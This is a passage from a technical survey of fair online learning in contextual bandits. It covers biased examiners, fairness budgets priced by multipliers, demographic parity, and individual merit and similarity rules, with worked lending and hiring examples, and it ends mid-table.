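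The value of κ* depends on how well a candidate's features reveal their group. It is 1, its lowest value, if no flat boundary through the origin separates the groups. If such a boundary exists, and the nearest candidate is 9/11 as far from it as the farthest, κ* is 100 and the bound is about 4.6 times as large. When features and group are almost interchangeable, it is hard to tell a prejudiced examiner from one who scores the features accurately.

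### When removing the bias costs nothing extra

T^(2/3) is the rate for the worst case, in which the best candidates in the two groups are almost equally good. For a fixed set of candidates, Gaucher and colleagues prove that regret grows only with log T, multiplied by the larger of two terms:

- d/Δ, where d is the number of features and Δ is the difference in true value between the best two candidates overall
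- κ/D², where D is the difference between the best candidates of the two groups and κ is the cost of measuring the bias with a variance of 1

The first term is the usual regret from finding the best candidate with unbiased scores, and the second is the regret added by correcting the examiner's bias. Suppose there are 10 features, Δ = 0.01 and κ = 1, so the first term is 1,000. If D is 0.2, the second term is 25 and doesn't change the order of the regret. If D is 0.02, the second term is 2,500 and dominates. The two terms are equal at D ≈ 0.032.

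The size of the bias appears in neither term. An examiner who takes half a point off every member of a group is no harder to correct than one who takes off a hundredth of a point, because the firm needs to know the bias equally precisely in both cases.

### What the learner must already know

The college has to know φ′, the description of each student with their sex changed. Someone has to decide, for example, which courses a woman would have taken at school if she had been a man. Chen and colleagues' 2025 paper assumes a known causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which, and leaves unobserved common causes to future work. Huh and colleagues take both descriptions as given. If the descriptions are wrong, the college can satisfy the constraint as calculated while real gaps remain. Random assignment would reveal the mistake only if the mistake also showed up in real students'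 results.

The examiner model similarly assumes that, given a candidate's features, their group has no effect on their true value, so the algorithm attributes any remaining difference in scores to prejudice. This assumption is sometimes right and sometimes contested. The model also assumes that the firm gets a score only by choosing the candidate, as when a manager reviews the work of people already hired. If the examiner marks written tests, the firm could submit blank papers under different names and measure the bias without hiring anyone.

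The assumption most likely to fail is that the bias is constant. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) models hiring where people favour candidates who resemble them and today's hires sit on tomorrow's hiring committee. Each group has a fixed true value, but the committee's average rating multiplies that value by a weight that rises with the group's share of past hires. Suppose the true values are 0.6 and 0.4 and the weight is simply the share. If the weaker group has 70% of the hires, its ratings average 0.28 and the stronger group's average 0.18. A standard bandit algorithm then hires more from the weaker group, whose ratings rise further. Faw and colleagues prove that UCB, a widely used bandit algorithm, has regret proportional to T in this setting.

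The remedy is to hire from all the groups in turn, in equal numbers, and drop a group only when its ratings are clearly lower. Equal hiring makes the weights nearly equal, so the firm can rank the groups correctly without estimating the bias. The regret grows with log T because the firm never has to hire from a group it has already dropped.

Taking turns works because groups with equal shares of hires get equal weight. It would not help against Gaucher and colleagues' examiner, whose bias doesn't depend on who has been hired. The guarantee also requires a small starting imbalance. Up to a constant, no group can begin with more past hires than the logarithm of the product of the number of groups and the number of rounds, which is about 14 for two groups and a million rounds. Many established firms have far more employees than that, mostly from one group.

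## What if the constraint has to hold only over the whole run?

If a fairness constraint covers the whole run, a lender that accepts too many people from one group this month can make up for it next month. Researchers usually treat such constraints as budgets. Each decision brings a reward and uses some of the budget, the learner sees both amounts only for the decision it made, and total use over T rounds must stay within the budget. They call this problem "contextual bandits with knapsacks", after the puzzle of packing the most valuable items into a bag with a weight limit.

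### Turning a disparity into a cost

Suppose a lender expects a million applicants, half from each group. It records a cost of +1 for each person it accepts from group A, −1 for each person it accepts from group B, and 0 for each rejection. The total cost is the number of people accepted from A minus the number accepted from B. A tolerance of 0.05 between the acceptance rates allows a difference of 0.05 × 500,000 = 25,000 people, which is a budget of 0.025 per applicant. A second cost with the signs reversed limits how far the lender can favour B.

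*Small Total-Cost Constraints in Contextual Bandits with Knapsacks, with Application to Fairness* (Chzhen, Giraud and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of this that works for any number of groups of any size. If a group makes up a share w of applicants, accepting one of its members has a cost of 1 − w and accepting anyone else has a cost of −w. These costs sum to zero when the group's acceptance rate equals the overall rate. For a group with 20% of applicants, the costs are 0.8 and −0.2, so four acceptances outside the group offset one inside it.

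### The price method

The standard way to keep within a budget is to put a price on the cost. Write r(x, a) for the learner's estimate of the reward from action a for applicant x, c(x, a) for its estimate of the cost, b for the budget per round and λ for the price, which starts at zero. In each round the learner does the following:

1. It chooses the action with the highest value of r(x, a) − λ × c(x, a).
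2. It observes the reward and the cost of that action and updates its estimates.
3. It changes the price to max(0, λ + s × (c(x, a) − b)), where s is a small number called the step size.

The price goes up when the cost is above the round's budget and down when it is below. If there are several costs, each has its own price. Chzhen and colleagues use the highest reward and the lowest cost that the data make plausible, so the learner tries actions it knows little about.

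Here are four rounds for the lender above. A repaid loan earns 1, a default earns 0 and a rejection earns 0.5. These rewards are the losses in the earlier converted table, halved and subtracted from 1. The step size is 0.2, far larger than a lender would use, so that the changes in the prices are easy to see. The estimate is the highest plausible chance that the applicant would repay.

| Round | Group | Estimate | Value of accepting | Value of rejecting | Decision | New price on A | New price on B |
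|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.5 | Accept | 0.195 | 0 |
| 2 | A | 0.65 | 0.455 | 0.5 | Reject | 0.190 | 0 |
| 3 | B | 0.40 | 0.590 | 0.5 | Accept | 0 | 0.195 |
| 4 | A | 0.65 | 0.845 | 0.5 | Accept | 0.195 | 0 |

In round 1 the price on A rises by 0.2 × (1 − 0.025) = 0.195. In round 2 that price makes a fairly good applicant from A not worth accepting. In round 3 the price favours an applicant from B, because accepting them reduces the total. The applicants in rounds 2 and 4 look identical to the lender, but it rejects the first and accepts the second because of the applicant in round 3.

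The penalty also protects a group that the lender has stopped accepting because a few bad loans led it to underestimate the group's repayment rate. While the lender keeps accepting people from A, the penalty on A rises until some applicants from B are worth accepting. Their repayments then correct the estimate.

### How small can the budget be?

A fairness budget should be small, but chance limits how small it can be. If the lender decided every application by tossing a fair coin, the number of people accepted from A minus the number from B would still vary, with a standard deviation of √(T/2), or about 707 for a million applicants. A lender with a much smaller budget could exceed it by chance while being perfectly fair. Chzhen and colleagues therefore aim for a total budget of about √T.

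Earlier methods generally needed a budget of at least T^(3/4), and many assumed one proportional to T. For a million applicants, with constants set to 1, T^(3/4) is about 31,600 people, more than the 25,000 that a tolerance of 0.05 allows.

The obstacle was the step size. Let λ* be the ideal price, the one the learner would use if it knew the population. With a step of 1/√T, the learner can overshoot its budget by about λ*√T, so it has to aim to spend that much less than its budget. In the worst case λ* is about 1/b, so the learner has to hold back about √T/b. That amount must be smaller than the whole budget, Tb, so b must be above T^(−1/4), or equivalently Tb must be above T^(3/4).

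A step of λ*/√T would reduce the overshoot to about √T, but the learner doesn't know λ*. Chzhen and colleagues find a suitable step by doubling. The learner starts with 1/√T and runs the price method until the overshoot passes a threshold of order √T. It then resets the price to zero, doubles the step and continues. Once the step is large enough, the overshoot is very unlikely to pass the threshold again. If λ* is 8, the learner therefore doubles the step about three times.

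Chzhen and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the total costs stay within the budget and the regret is at most about (1 + λ*)√T, ignoring logarithms. The ideal price, λ*, is the reward the learner loses for each unit by which the budget shrinks. It is zero when the constraint doesn't change the best policy. If λ* is 2 and the learner keeps 0.001 per round in reserve, then over a million rounds it loses about 2,000 in reward because of the reserve and about 1,000 more while learning. They also sketch an argument that no method can do better in general.

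The theorem is hard to use because its constants are so large. With a failure probability of 5%, the required reserve would fit within this lender's budget only after about 6 trillion applicants. Chzhen and colleagues say they aimed for readable proofs and that the constants are much larger than necessary.

### Rides to court

Chzhen and colleagues tested the method on a problem from Chohlas-Wood and co-authors. A court wants people to turn up for their hearings and can offer each person a ride, a transit voucher or nothing. It can afford rides for 5% of people and vouchers for 20%. Help has more effect in one group than in the other, so without a fairness constraint that group would get most of it. Chzhen and colleagues did not have access to the real data, so they simulated 10,000 people, half in each group. The table shows the averages when the court had to give both groups almost exactly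 the same help. The last column is the difference between the groups in the number of people helped, averaged over rides and vouchers.

| | Appeared in court | Rides (limit 500) | Vouchers (limit 2,000) | Difference between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy with full knowledge | 4,688 | – | – | – |
| Step 0.01 | 4,651 | 519 | 1,984 | 6 |
| Step 0.02 | 4,613 | 492 | 1,967 | 4 |
| Step 0.1 | 4,502 | 471 | 1,960 | 3 |
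| Doubling step | 4,581 | 498 | 1,971 | 5 |
| Ideal prices, never changed | 4,402 | 499 | 1,056 | 411 |

With the smallest step, the learner overspent on rides, and with the largest it left some of the budget unused. The doubling method stayed within both limits and fell 107 appearances short of the best policy, which is close to √T, or 100 here. The learner in the last row started with the ideal prices but still had to estimate how people respond to help. It treated the groups far more unequally because its prices could not change when one group got ahead.

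The best policy with a tolerance of 0.025 achieved 4,731 appearances, 43 more per 10,000 people than under near-exact equality. This tolerance is loose, since it allows one group to receive 250 more of the 500 available rides than the other, for example 375 against 125.

The experiment is a fairly easy test. The court knew every cost in advance and had to learn only the rewards, and the researchers chose some settings after seeing which worked well. The theorem's threshold for doubling the step was so high that the step never doubled, so the researchers replaced it with a threshold of about 31 people.

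### Prices as a game

*Contextual Bandits with Packing and Covering Constraints* (Slivkins, Sankararaman and colleagues, 2022) treats the price method as a repeated game between two algorithms. The first chooses actions to maximise reward minus priced costs. The second sets the prices to minimise that payoff, which means putting the highest prices on the constraints that the first is breaking. Any algorithm with a suitable regret guarantee can fill either role. The method handles packing constraints, which set a maximum, and covering constraints, which set a minimum. For example, a lender could require at most 10,000 defaults and at least 50,000 loans to group B.

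They prove that regret and violation both grow as √T if the budget is proportional to T and some policy satisfies every constraint by a positive margin. The learner has to know the size of this margin, but not the policy. Without such a margin, the rate is T^(3/4). *Multi-Armed Bandits with Minimum Aggregated Revenue Constraints* (2025) reports the same two rates in later work on contextual bandits, √T with a known margin and T^(3/4) without one.

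Demographic parity with a positive tolerance always leaves some slack, because rejecting everyone uses none of the budget. A small budget is a bigger problem, because the √T bound also contains a factor of T divided by the budget. That factor is 40 for the lender with a tolerance of 0.05, but with a budget of √T it is √T, which makes the bound as large as T, the length of the run. Chzhen and colleagues' method is better suited to tight fairness constraints.

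### When the applicants change

Both methods assume that applicants come from a fixed population. Slivkins and colleagues give an example of what can go wrong otherwise. Suppose a lender can afford only a limited number of loans, and all the applicants in the first half of the run are of medium quality. In the second half, they will be either all excellent or all poor. The lender can't know during the first half whether to spend its budget or save it, so its average regret can't shrink to zero if it keeps to the budget.

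Sarkar and Sinha (2026), in *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts*, prove bounds of about √T for applicants who arrive in any order, but only for relaxed versions of the problem. When costs can't be negative, the total cost can exceed the budget by a factor of about log T, which is 14 for a million rounds. In their other results for arbitrary arrivals, they compare the learner only with policies whose expected cost is zero or less for each applicant separately.

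The second kind of result has little value for group fairness. Accepting someone from group A has a positive cost however many people from B the lender accepts, and under the reversed cost the same is true of accepting someone from B, so the only policy in the comparison is the one that rejects everyone. Sarkar and Sinha also give a bound that fits group fairness, in which the comparison policy has to meet the budget only in total. It assumes a fixed population, and for a budget of √T both regret and violation can grow as T^(3/4).

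### Demographic parity is the easy case

Under demographic parity, the lender knows how each decision affects parity as soon as the decision is made. Pasteris, Hicks and Mavroudis (2024), in *Fairness with Exponential Weights*, use this to achieve exact parity in every round, so their learner does not need a long-run total.

Their method keeps a separate bandit learner for each group and repairs the combined policy before using it. Suppose the learners would accept 60% of group A and 50% of group B:

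1. For each action, the method raises the group with the lower rate to the level of the other. Everyone in B gets an extra 0.1 on their chance of acceptance, and everyone in A an extra 0.1 on their chance of rejection.
2. The chances now add up to 1.1 for each person. The method divides them by 1.2, which is 1 plus the two increases, so that they add up to about 0.92.
3. It splits the remaining 0.08 equally between acceptance and rejection.

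Both groups end up with an acceptance rate of about 54%. An applicant who had a 90% chance of acceptance before the repair now has a 79% chance in group A and an 87.5% chance in group B. The method also penalises the learners for the gap, so the repairs should become smaller over time.

The regret against the best policy with exact parity grows as √T, even if an adversary chooses the applicants and their outcomes. The constants matter here too, since with two groups and 100 types of applicant, the bound for a million applicants is about 94,000 on the halved losses, or 188,000 mistakes.

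To achieve parity, the lender still has to know how applicants' features are distributed within each group. Pasteris and colleagues show how to estimate this from everyone who applies, including the people the lender rejects, but parity in the wider population is then only approximate. The lender must also know each applicant's group before it decides. Chzhen, Giraud and Stoltz (2021), in *A Unified Approach to Fair Online Learning via Blackwell Approachability*, study a learner that finds out the group only after deciding and has to rely on what other features reveal about it.

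Equal opportunity is harder to enforce this way because the lender has to estimate how many good applicants each group contains. Accepting a good applicant from A would add 1 divided by the number of good applicants in A to the running total, accepting one from B would subtract 1 divided by the number in B, and every other decision would leave the total unchanged. The lender can observe everything in this calculation except the two denominators. The earlier predictor underestimated repayment in group B, so it would make the denominator for B too low. The running total would then be zero while the lender accepted 75% of the good applicants in A and 45% of those in B, and the price method would not correct the gap.

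### Fair in total, unfair throughout

Suppose the lender's acceptance rate is 0.1 higher for group A during the first 500,000 applications, and 0.1 higher for group B during the next 500,000. It accepts 25,000 more people from A than from B in the first half and 25,000 fewer in the second. The total cost is zero, so the lender satisfies the long-run constraint even with a tolerance of zero, although it never treated the groups equally. A tolerance of 0.05 allows a cost of 0.025 per applicant. This lender's gap costs 0.05, which is 0.025 too much, so the positive total, in which the two halves don't cancel, would be 0.025 × 1,000,000 = 25,000.

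*Eluder-Dimension-Free Regret for Stage-Wise Constrained Contextual Bandits via Offline Regression* (2025) raises a similar objection to constraints averaged over a population, where slack in one case can offset an unsafe decision in another. Any group measure allows some offsetting between people, since an acceptance rate is an average. A long-run total also allows it between people who applied years apart. *Bandits in Flux* (2026) allows temporary violations as long as their average over time shrinks to zero, but acknowledges that even rare violations can do serious harm.

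One reply is that the price method would not behave like this lender, even though the constraint allows it. With a step of 0.001, each person accepted from A beyond the tolerance adds about 0.001 to A's price. At a price of about 0.5, even an applicant from A who is certain to repay is no longer worth accepting, so the excess over any stretch of the run is limited to about 500 people. A gap of 0.1 exceeds the tolerance by 0.025 per applicant on the cost scale, so it can last for at most about 20,000 applicants. Unused tolerance doesn't accumulate, because the price never goes below zero, so a gap that opens after a long period of equal treatment raises the price as quickly as one at the start.

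That argument depends on the step size. A gap would last longer with a smaller step or with wrong estimates of the costs, as in the equal opportunity example.

A regulator could instead apply the constraint to shorter periods, such as 100 periods of 10,000 applicants, so that a gap in one period could not offset a gap in another. Chance affects the gap more in short periods, though. A lender that decided every application by a fair coin toss would have a gap with a standard deviation of 0.014 in each period, compared with 0.0014 over the full million. It would break a tolerance of 0.01 in about half the periods, so the tolerance would have to be looser.

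The lender could instead use a positive total, but it can't calculate one from individual costs, because each acceptance from A would count as a violation that no acceptance from B could offset. The lender has to take the positive part of the policy's overall gap in each round, which for demographic parity requires knowing the distribution of features in each group. With that knowledge, it could use Pasteris and colleagues' method and have no gap.

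Offsetting is easier to defend when the people disadvantaged early in the run are the ones compensated later. Zhou, Mareček and Shorten (2025), in *Online Learning with Multiple Fairness Regularizers via Graph-Structured Feedback*, use the example of rules that give political parties equal advertising space overall. A party that gets too little space one week can get more the next, provided the election hasn't happened yet. But a person refused a loan in the first half of the run gains nothing when the lender favours other members of their group in the second half.

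## What if fairness is owed to individuals and not to groups?

A group constraint applies only to averages, so a lender can satisfy it by keeping the true positive rates of two groups equal and still turn down a good applicant while lending to a worse one. A constraint on individuals compares one person with another, so the lender can't make up for treating one person badly by treating someone else well. Researchers have studied two such constraints with bandit feedback. Merit forbids favouring a worse applicant over a better one, and similarity requires that similar people get nearly the same chance of a loan.

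### The merit rule

Joseph and colleagues begin with a simple case. In each round, the learner picks from the same k kinds of candidate and sees the result only for the one it picked. With probability at least 1 − δ, it has to obey the merit rule in every round.

Someone who already knew the expected outcomes could follow the rule without losing any reward, so any loss comes from having to learn them. A greedy learner favours whoever has done best so far, who may just have been lucky. A learner with an uncertainty bonus favours candidates it has rarely tried, and some of them will turn out to be worse. Ordinary low-regret learners favour worse candidates in a shrinking share of rounds, but *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* points out that the number of people affected can still be large. It also argues against allowing occasional lapses, because a learner allowed to be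 unfair 1% of the time might be unfair to every member of a group that makes up 1% of applicants.

### Chained confidence intervals

The learner keeps a confidence interval for each candidate, a range that very probably contains the true expected outcome. If two intervals overlap, the candidates might be equally good, so the learner must give them the same chance. Suppose there are three candidates:

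| | Estimate | Interval with a margin of 0.06 | Interval with a margin of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.64 to 0.76 | 0.66 to 0.74 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.54 to 0.66 | 0.56 to 0.64 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.44 to 0.56 | 0.46 to 0.54 |

With a margin of 0.06, the intervals for A and C don't overlap, which is enough to show that A is better. But A's interval overlaps B's, so A and B must have equal chances, and B's overlaps C's, so B and C must too. All three therefore get a chance of one third. Joseph and colleagues call A and C "chained". With a margin of 0.04, no intervals overlap, and the learner can pick A every time.

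The algorithm picks at random among the candidates chained to the one with the highest upper limit, and permanently drops the rest. By the paper's formula for the margin, with δ = 0.05 and estimates equal to the true values, the chain in the example breaks after about 14,000 rounds. Picking at random loses 0.1 per round on average, so the learner loses about 1,400 by then. Without the merit rule, it could drop C once A's interval lay entirely above C's, after about 3,000 rounds, and B after about 10,000. Its total loss would then be about 650.

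### Why many candidates are expensive

The loss grows quickly with the number of candidates because chains get longer. After t rounds of random picks, each of k candidates has about t/k results, so each interval is about √(k/t) wide. A chain of k intervals can stretch over k times that width, and the candidate at the bottom may be that much worse than the one at the top. Adding up the losses gives a regret of about √(k³T), compared with √(kT) without the rule. For a million rounds, with constants set to 1 and logarithms left out:

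| Candidates k | Regret without the rule | Regret with the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1,732 | 5,196 |
| 10 | 3,162 | 31,623 |
| 30 | 5,477 | 164,317 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

With 100 candidates, the bound is at least as large as the length of the run, so the learner may still be picking at random at the end.

Joseph and colleagues prove that no fair algorithm can avoid the k³. In their construction, the candidates' expected outcomes rise in small steps. Candidate i has an expected outcome of either 1/3 + i/(3k) or one step higher, with equal probability, so each candidate has a one in four chance of being exactly as good as the next one up. With ten candidates, a step is 0.033. The learner can soon tell the best candidates from the worst, but it can't favour anyone until it can tell neighbours apart. That takes about k² results for each candidate, and so about k³ rounds, during which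 the learner loses about 0.15 per round. The bound holds even under a weaker rule that only requires equally good candidates to have equal chances.

In practice a lender would judge people by their features, and would not need to pick exactly one. *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits* covers these cases when a weighted sum of features predicts the outcome. If there are places for m people, the learner sorts the chains by their highest upper limit and accepts whole chains until it reaches one that doesn't fit, then draws lots within that chain. If there is no quota, it accepts everyone chained to somebody who might be worth accepting, which with high probability includes every applicant who is. Under this rule, the lender in the ten-loan example could not reject a creditworthy group, because the interval after ten loans is far too wide to show that the group isn't worth accepting.

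The same paper improved the regret guarantee for groups that each have their own formula. With 10 features and 5 groups, the 2016 guarantee becomes meaningful after about 15.6 million rounds, and the later one after 62,500 (again with constants of 1). But if the learner must choose from a continuous set of options and the two best corners of that set are equally good, every fair algorithm's regret grows in proportion to T.

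### Learners that may answer "don't know"

Joseph and colleagues also worked out which prediction problems allow fair learning, using a model of learning called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows". For each case, a KWIK learner must either give a prediction accurate to within ε or answer "don't know". If it answers "don't know", it sees the outcome. A learner is better if it gives fewer "don't know" answers in the worst case.

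A lender can build a fair policy from KWIK learners by running one for each group. If any learner outputs "don't know" for a current applicant, the lender picks among all the current applicants at random. Otherwise it puts an interval of ±ε around each prediction and applies the chaining rule.

A fair learner can also be converted into a KWIK learner. To estimate an applicant's unknown repayment chance, the KWIK learner checks how a fair lender would choose between that applicant and a single rival whose known repayment chance is 0.1, then 0.2, and so on up to 1. If the lender would favour the applicant over every rival up to 0.6 and favour the rival from 0.7 upwards, the applicant's repayment chance must be between 0.6 and 0.7, since a fair lender only ever favours the better of the two. If there are several rivals against whom the applicant would have an equal chance of being chosen, the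 KWIK learner outputs "don't know". This can't happen often unless the lender has high regret, because at least one of those rivals differs from the applicant by ε or more. So the problems that allow fair learning with low regret are roughly the ones that KWIK learners can solve.

Requiring fairness to individuals makes some easy problems very hard. Suppose a person repays if and only if they have every feature on some list, such as a degree and no previous default, and the lender doesn't know the list. An ordinary learning algorithm starts with all d features on its list and removes a feature whenever somebody repays without it. Its regret is of order k²d for k groups, and k²d is 80 for two groups and 20 features. But the algorithm is unfair, because it favours people it has established will repay over equally good people whose repayment is still uncertain.

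A fair learner can't do that, and it may gather evidence very slowly. Suppose applicants arrive in order of how many features they have, fewest first, and all of them default. Each default shows only that one combination isn't enough, and the next combination might be exactly the list. With 20 features there are over a million combinations. Joseph and colleagues' bound implies that a fair learner can lose about 131,000 repayments over the first 524,000 rounds. This is the worst possible order of arrival, and real applicants would usually be more informative.

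### A price of one logarithm

The rule sacrifices much less reward when the options are few and fixed and near-ties between them are rare. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) studies a platform that chooses a video creator to show to each viewer. Fairness here protects the creators. The rule must hold for every possible viewer in every round with probability 1 − 1/T, which is stricter than requiring it only for the viewers who arrive.

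They prove that the best possible regret rises from order log T to order log² T. To order two creators correctly with probability 1 − 1/T, the learner needs a margin of about √(log T/t) after t rounds. Viewers for whom the two creators are closer than that fall in what they call the "confusion zone", where the learner must choose at random. If near-ties are rare, a fraction of about √(log T/t) of viewers are in the zone, and each random choice increases regret by up to √(log T/t). The regret per round is therefore about log T/t, which sums to order log² T over T rounds. An unconstrained learner can follow its best guess without this margin, so its regret is only about 1/t per round.

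Over a million rounds, with constants set to 1, log T is about 14 and log² T is about 191, compared with 1,000 for the √T that applies when near-ties can be common. The result also assumes that each creator is clearly the best for some fixed share of viewers, and that those viewers are varied enough for the platform to keep learning about that creator. The corresponding assumption in lending would fail for a group of applicants whom the lender would rarely choose.

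Zhang and Wang show that an existing algorithm already follows the rule when there are only two options and rewards change smoothly with the viewer's features. With two options, identifying the worse one settles the whole ordering. With three or more, the algorithm may drop an option without determining how it compares with all the others.

### When nobody can write down who is similar

Merit compares people by the outcome the lender is trying to predict, but sometimes fairness should depend on something else. Gillen, Jung and colleagues (2018), in *Online Learning with an Unknown Fairness Metric*, give the example of a college that wants to correct for past discrimination, even if it expects the students it favours to get lower grades. Another policymaker might want to compare people only on things they can change. Dwork and colleagues' rule can express such aims because it doesn't specify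 how to measure the distance between people, but somebody then has to assign a distance to every pair, which few people could do.

Gillen and colleagues replace the numbers with an auditor who can recognise unfair treatment but can't define it. In each round, k people arrive, the learner sets each person's chance of being the one it picks, and the auditor points out every pair whose chances differ too much, without saying by how much. If the auditor objects to chances of 0.6 and 0.2, the learner finds out only that the distance between those two people is below 0.4.

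To make the distance learnable, they assume it is a Mahalanobis distance, which is the ordinary straight-line distance measured after multiplying the features by an unknown matrix. For example, income might count fully and time at the current address a fifth as much. Two people who differ by 0.3 in income and 0.5 in time at address, on scales from 0 to 1, are then √(0.3² + 0.1²) ≈ 0.32 apart.

The learner has two conflicting goals when it chooses which guess about the matrix to act on. It finds the true distance quickly by acting on a guess in the middle of those that fit the auditor's objections so far, because each new objection then rules out a large share of them. It earns the most reward by acting on the most permissive guess that still fits, but an objection to that guess may rule out very little. Gillen and colleagues do well on both goals. Regret grows as √T, and the number of rounds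 with a violation larger than ε is of order k²d² log(d/ε), where k is the number of people per round and d is the number of features. With four people per round, five features and ε of one in a million, that is about 6,200 rounds if the constant is 1, however long the run.

The rule applies only to people who arrive in the same round. Gillen and colleagues note that if it also applied across rounds, no learner could keep both regret and violations growing more slowly than T. Decisions made before the learner had any information about the distance would constrain its later ones.

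### Panels of auditors

Bechavod and Roth change two parts of this. Their learner sees outcomes only for the people it accepts, and they replace the single auditor with a panel, because people affected by the decisions might not trust any one person's judgement. The auditors can disagree, their judgements need not follow a formula, and the panel can change every round. A pair counts as a violation if a chosen share of the panel objects to it.

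A panel is no harder to learn from than a single auditor, because for each pair of applicants it acts like one auditor with one distance. Suppose that five auditors privately put the distance between two applicants at 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.50, with an allowed slack of 0.05. If three objections are needed, the panel objects exactly when the two applicants' chances differ by more than 0.25, which is the third auditor's distance plus the slack. If one objection is enough, the limit is 0.10, and if all five must object, it is 0.55. A different auditor may be decisive for another pair.

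The learner then has to weigh objections against mistakes. Bechavod and Roth add them into a combined loss for each round:

number of mistakes + C × (chance of the favoured person − chance of the other person),

where the pair is one that the panel reported, and the term in C is zero if there was no objection. The learner can treat this as an ordinary classification problem by adding invented applicants to the round. It adds C copies of the favoured person, marked as defaulters, and C copies of the other, marked as repayers. A rule that keeps favouring the same person now makes more mistakes. The learner chose the marks itself, so none of these outcomes are missing.

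For the real applicants, it gives every rejection a known loss of one half, the same trick that turns apple tasting into a bandit problem. This makes the problem a "semi-bandit" one, in which the learner makes several decisions per round and sees the loss from each. Algorithms for such problems already exist, and Bechavod and Roth prove that if one of them has low regret, the combined loss is low too, apart from a factor that grows with the number of applicants and with C.

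The weight C on unfairness has to be large enough that a learner can't make up for the auditors' objections by avoiding mistakes. Bechavod (2024), in *Monotone Individual Fairness*, points out that with equal weights on mistakes and unfairness, a learner could have a low combined loss and violate fairness in every round. But a large C makes the regret bound worse, so Bechavod lets the weight rise as the auditors object, much like the multipliers used for long-run constraints. The paper also allows any rule for combining the auditors' votes, as long as an extra objection never cancels a violation.

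### The price of not seeing rejected applicants

Bechavod's algorithms have a regret of order √T and violations in about T^(3/4) rounds if the learner sees every outcome. With one-sided feedback, the orders are T^(2/3) and T^(5/6). In both cases a setting b moves the learner along a frontier, multiplying the regret bound by T^(2b) and dividing the violation bound by T^b. For a million rounds, with constants set to 1:

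| Feedback | b | Regret | Rounds with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| All outcomes | 0 | 1,000 | 31,623 |
| All outcomes | 1/12 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| All outcomes | 1/4 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Accepted only | 0 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Accepted only | 1/18 | 46,416 | 46,416 |
| Accepted only | 1/12 | 100,000 | 31,623 |
| Accepted only | 1/6 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |

When b is 0, not seeing the outcomes of rejected applicants multiplies the regret bound by 10 and the violation bound by about 3. Bringing the violation bound back down to 31,623 makes the regret bound 100 times what it is with full information. In either setting, halving the violation bound quadruples the regret bound. Bechavod proves no matching lower bounds, so a better algorithm might narrow the gap between the two settings.

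Even the best row with one-sided feedback and a useful regret bound is not very reassuring to an applicant. At b = 0, one round in ten may contain a pair of people whom the panel thinks the lender treated unfairly. Gillen and colleagues' result of a few thousand violations looks much better, but it depends on a single auditor whose distance has a known form.

Setting the constants to 1 also understates the bounds. In the full-information theorem, the regret bound includes factors for the number of applicants per round and the richness of the set of rules. With 10 applicants per round and rules that are lists of required features drawn from 20, those factors come to about 74,000, and the bound is uninformative until after 54 million rounds. With a slack of 0.05, the bound on violations has a factor of about 147,000. It grows as T^(3/4), so it falls below an average of one violation per round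 only after about 5 × 10²⁰ rounds.

The algorithm also needs a lot of computing. It can't calculate its acceptance probabilities directly, because its policy exists only as a way of drawing random rules. Instead, it draws many rules and reports to the auditors how often each applicant would be accepted, then asks about slightly smaller violations to allow for the estimation error. With the same 10 applicants and a slack of 0.05, the formula gives about 500,000 draws per round, each of which requires solving an ordinary learning problem. The earlier methods needed to solve T such problems per round, a million here, so the saving is modest at this scale.

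### A ramp instead of a step

If someone does write down the distance, the learner can follow the similarity rule in every round. *Optimal Learning in Fairness-Aware Contextual Bandits* (Xue, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses Dwork and colleagues' rule and sets the distance to L times an ordinary distance between lists of features, with each feature scaled from 0 to 1. Unlike the auditors' rule, this covers everyone who might apply, not only those who arrive together. The policy can still change from round to round.

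An ordinary cut-off jumps from a 0% chance to a 100% chance, which no finite L allows, because the policy needs a distance of at least 1/L to make that change. With a single score and L = 10, the steepest permitted policy is a ramp across a tenth of the scale. If scores are spread evenly and the best cut-off is 0.6, the best ramp runs from 0.55 to 0.65, and somebody scoring exactly 0.6 has a 50% chance.

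The ramp loses little because the lender makes wrong decisions only when accepting and rejecting are nearly equally good. Suppose the gain from accepting someone is their score minus 0.6. The average loss per applicant is then 1/(24L²). At L = 10, this is about 0.0004, or 417 over a million applicants. Halving L makes the ramp twice as wide and quadruples the loss. Xue and colleagues prove that in general the loss shrinks as 1/L² once L is large enough. Regret against the best fair policy doesn't include this loss.

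The ramp also provides exploration without any deliberate effort. Someone with a score of 0.57 has a 20% chance of acceptance, so the lender keeps seeing outcomes from people below the cut-off. Xue and colleagues' algorithm starts by tossing a fair coin for everybody, which satisfies the rule because it treats everyone alike. If the constants are set to 1, this phase lasts about 8,200 of a million rounds. After that, the algorithm uses the ramp it estimates to be best. Xue and colleagues prove that it needs no further deliberate exploration if features vary continuously and there are people everywhere on the scale.

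Their proof fails when there are gaps in the scores. If nobody scores between 0.55 and 0.65, the ramp is empty and the lender is in effect using a plain cut-off. The same is true for a group whose members all score well below the ramp. For such populations, Xue and colleagues have another algorithm, which uses the most favourable estimates the data allow and achieves the same rate.

### What ten features cost

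Regret under this rule is of order √T for up to three features, ignoring logarithms. With d ≥ 4 features, it is of order √T + T^((d−2)/(d−1)), and a matching lower bound shows that no algorithm can do better for one common distance.

The extra term appears because the lender must choose more than where to put the cut-off. With two features, the cut-off is a line across a square, and the rule allows the chance of acceptance to vary gradually along it. The lender gains by raising that chance where most people near the line are slightly on the good side and lowering it where most are slightly on the bad side. To find the best policy, it therefore has to know how applicants are spread around the line, even if it already knows exactly who would repay.

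With d features, the line becomes a surface with d − 1 dimensions. When d is at least 4, an estimate from n applicants of how to vary the chance over this surface is off by about n^(−1/(d−1)). Over T rounds, these errors add up to about T^((d−2)/(d−1)). The constants in the table are again 1, and the last column shows how long it takes for the average regret per applicant to fall to 0.01.

| Features | Rate | Regret over a million applicants | Applicants needed |
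|---|---|---|---|
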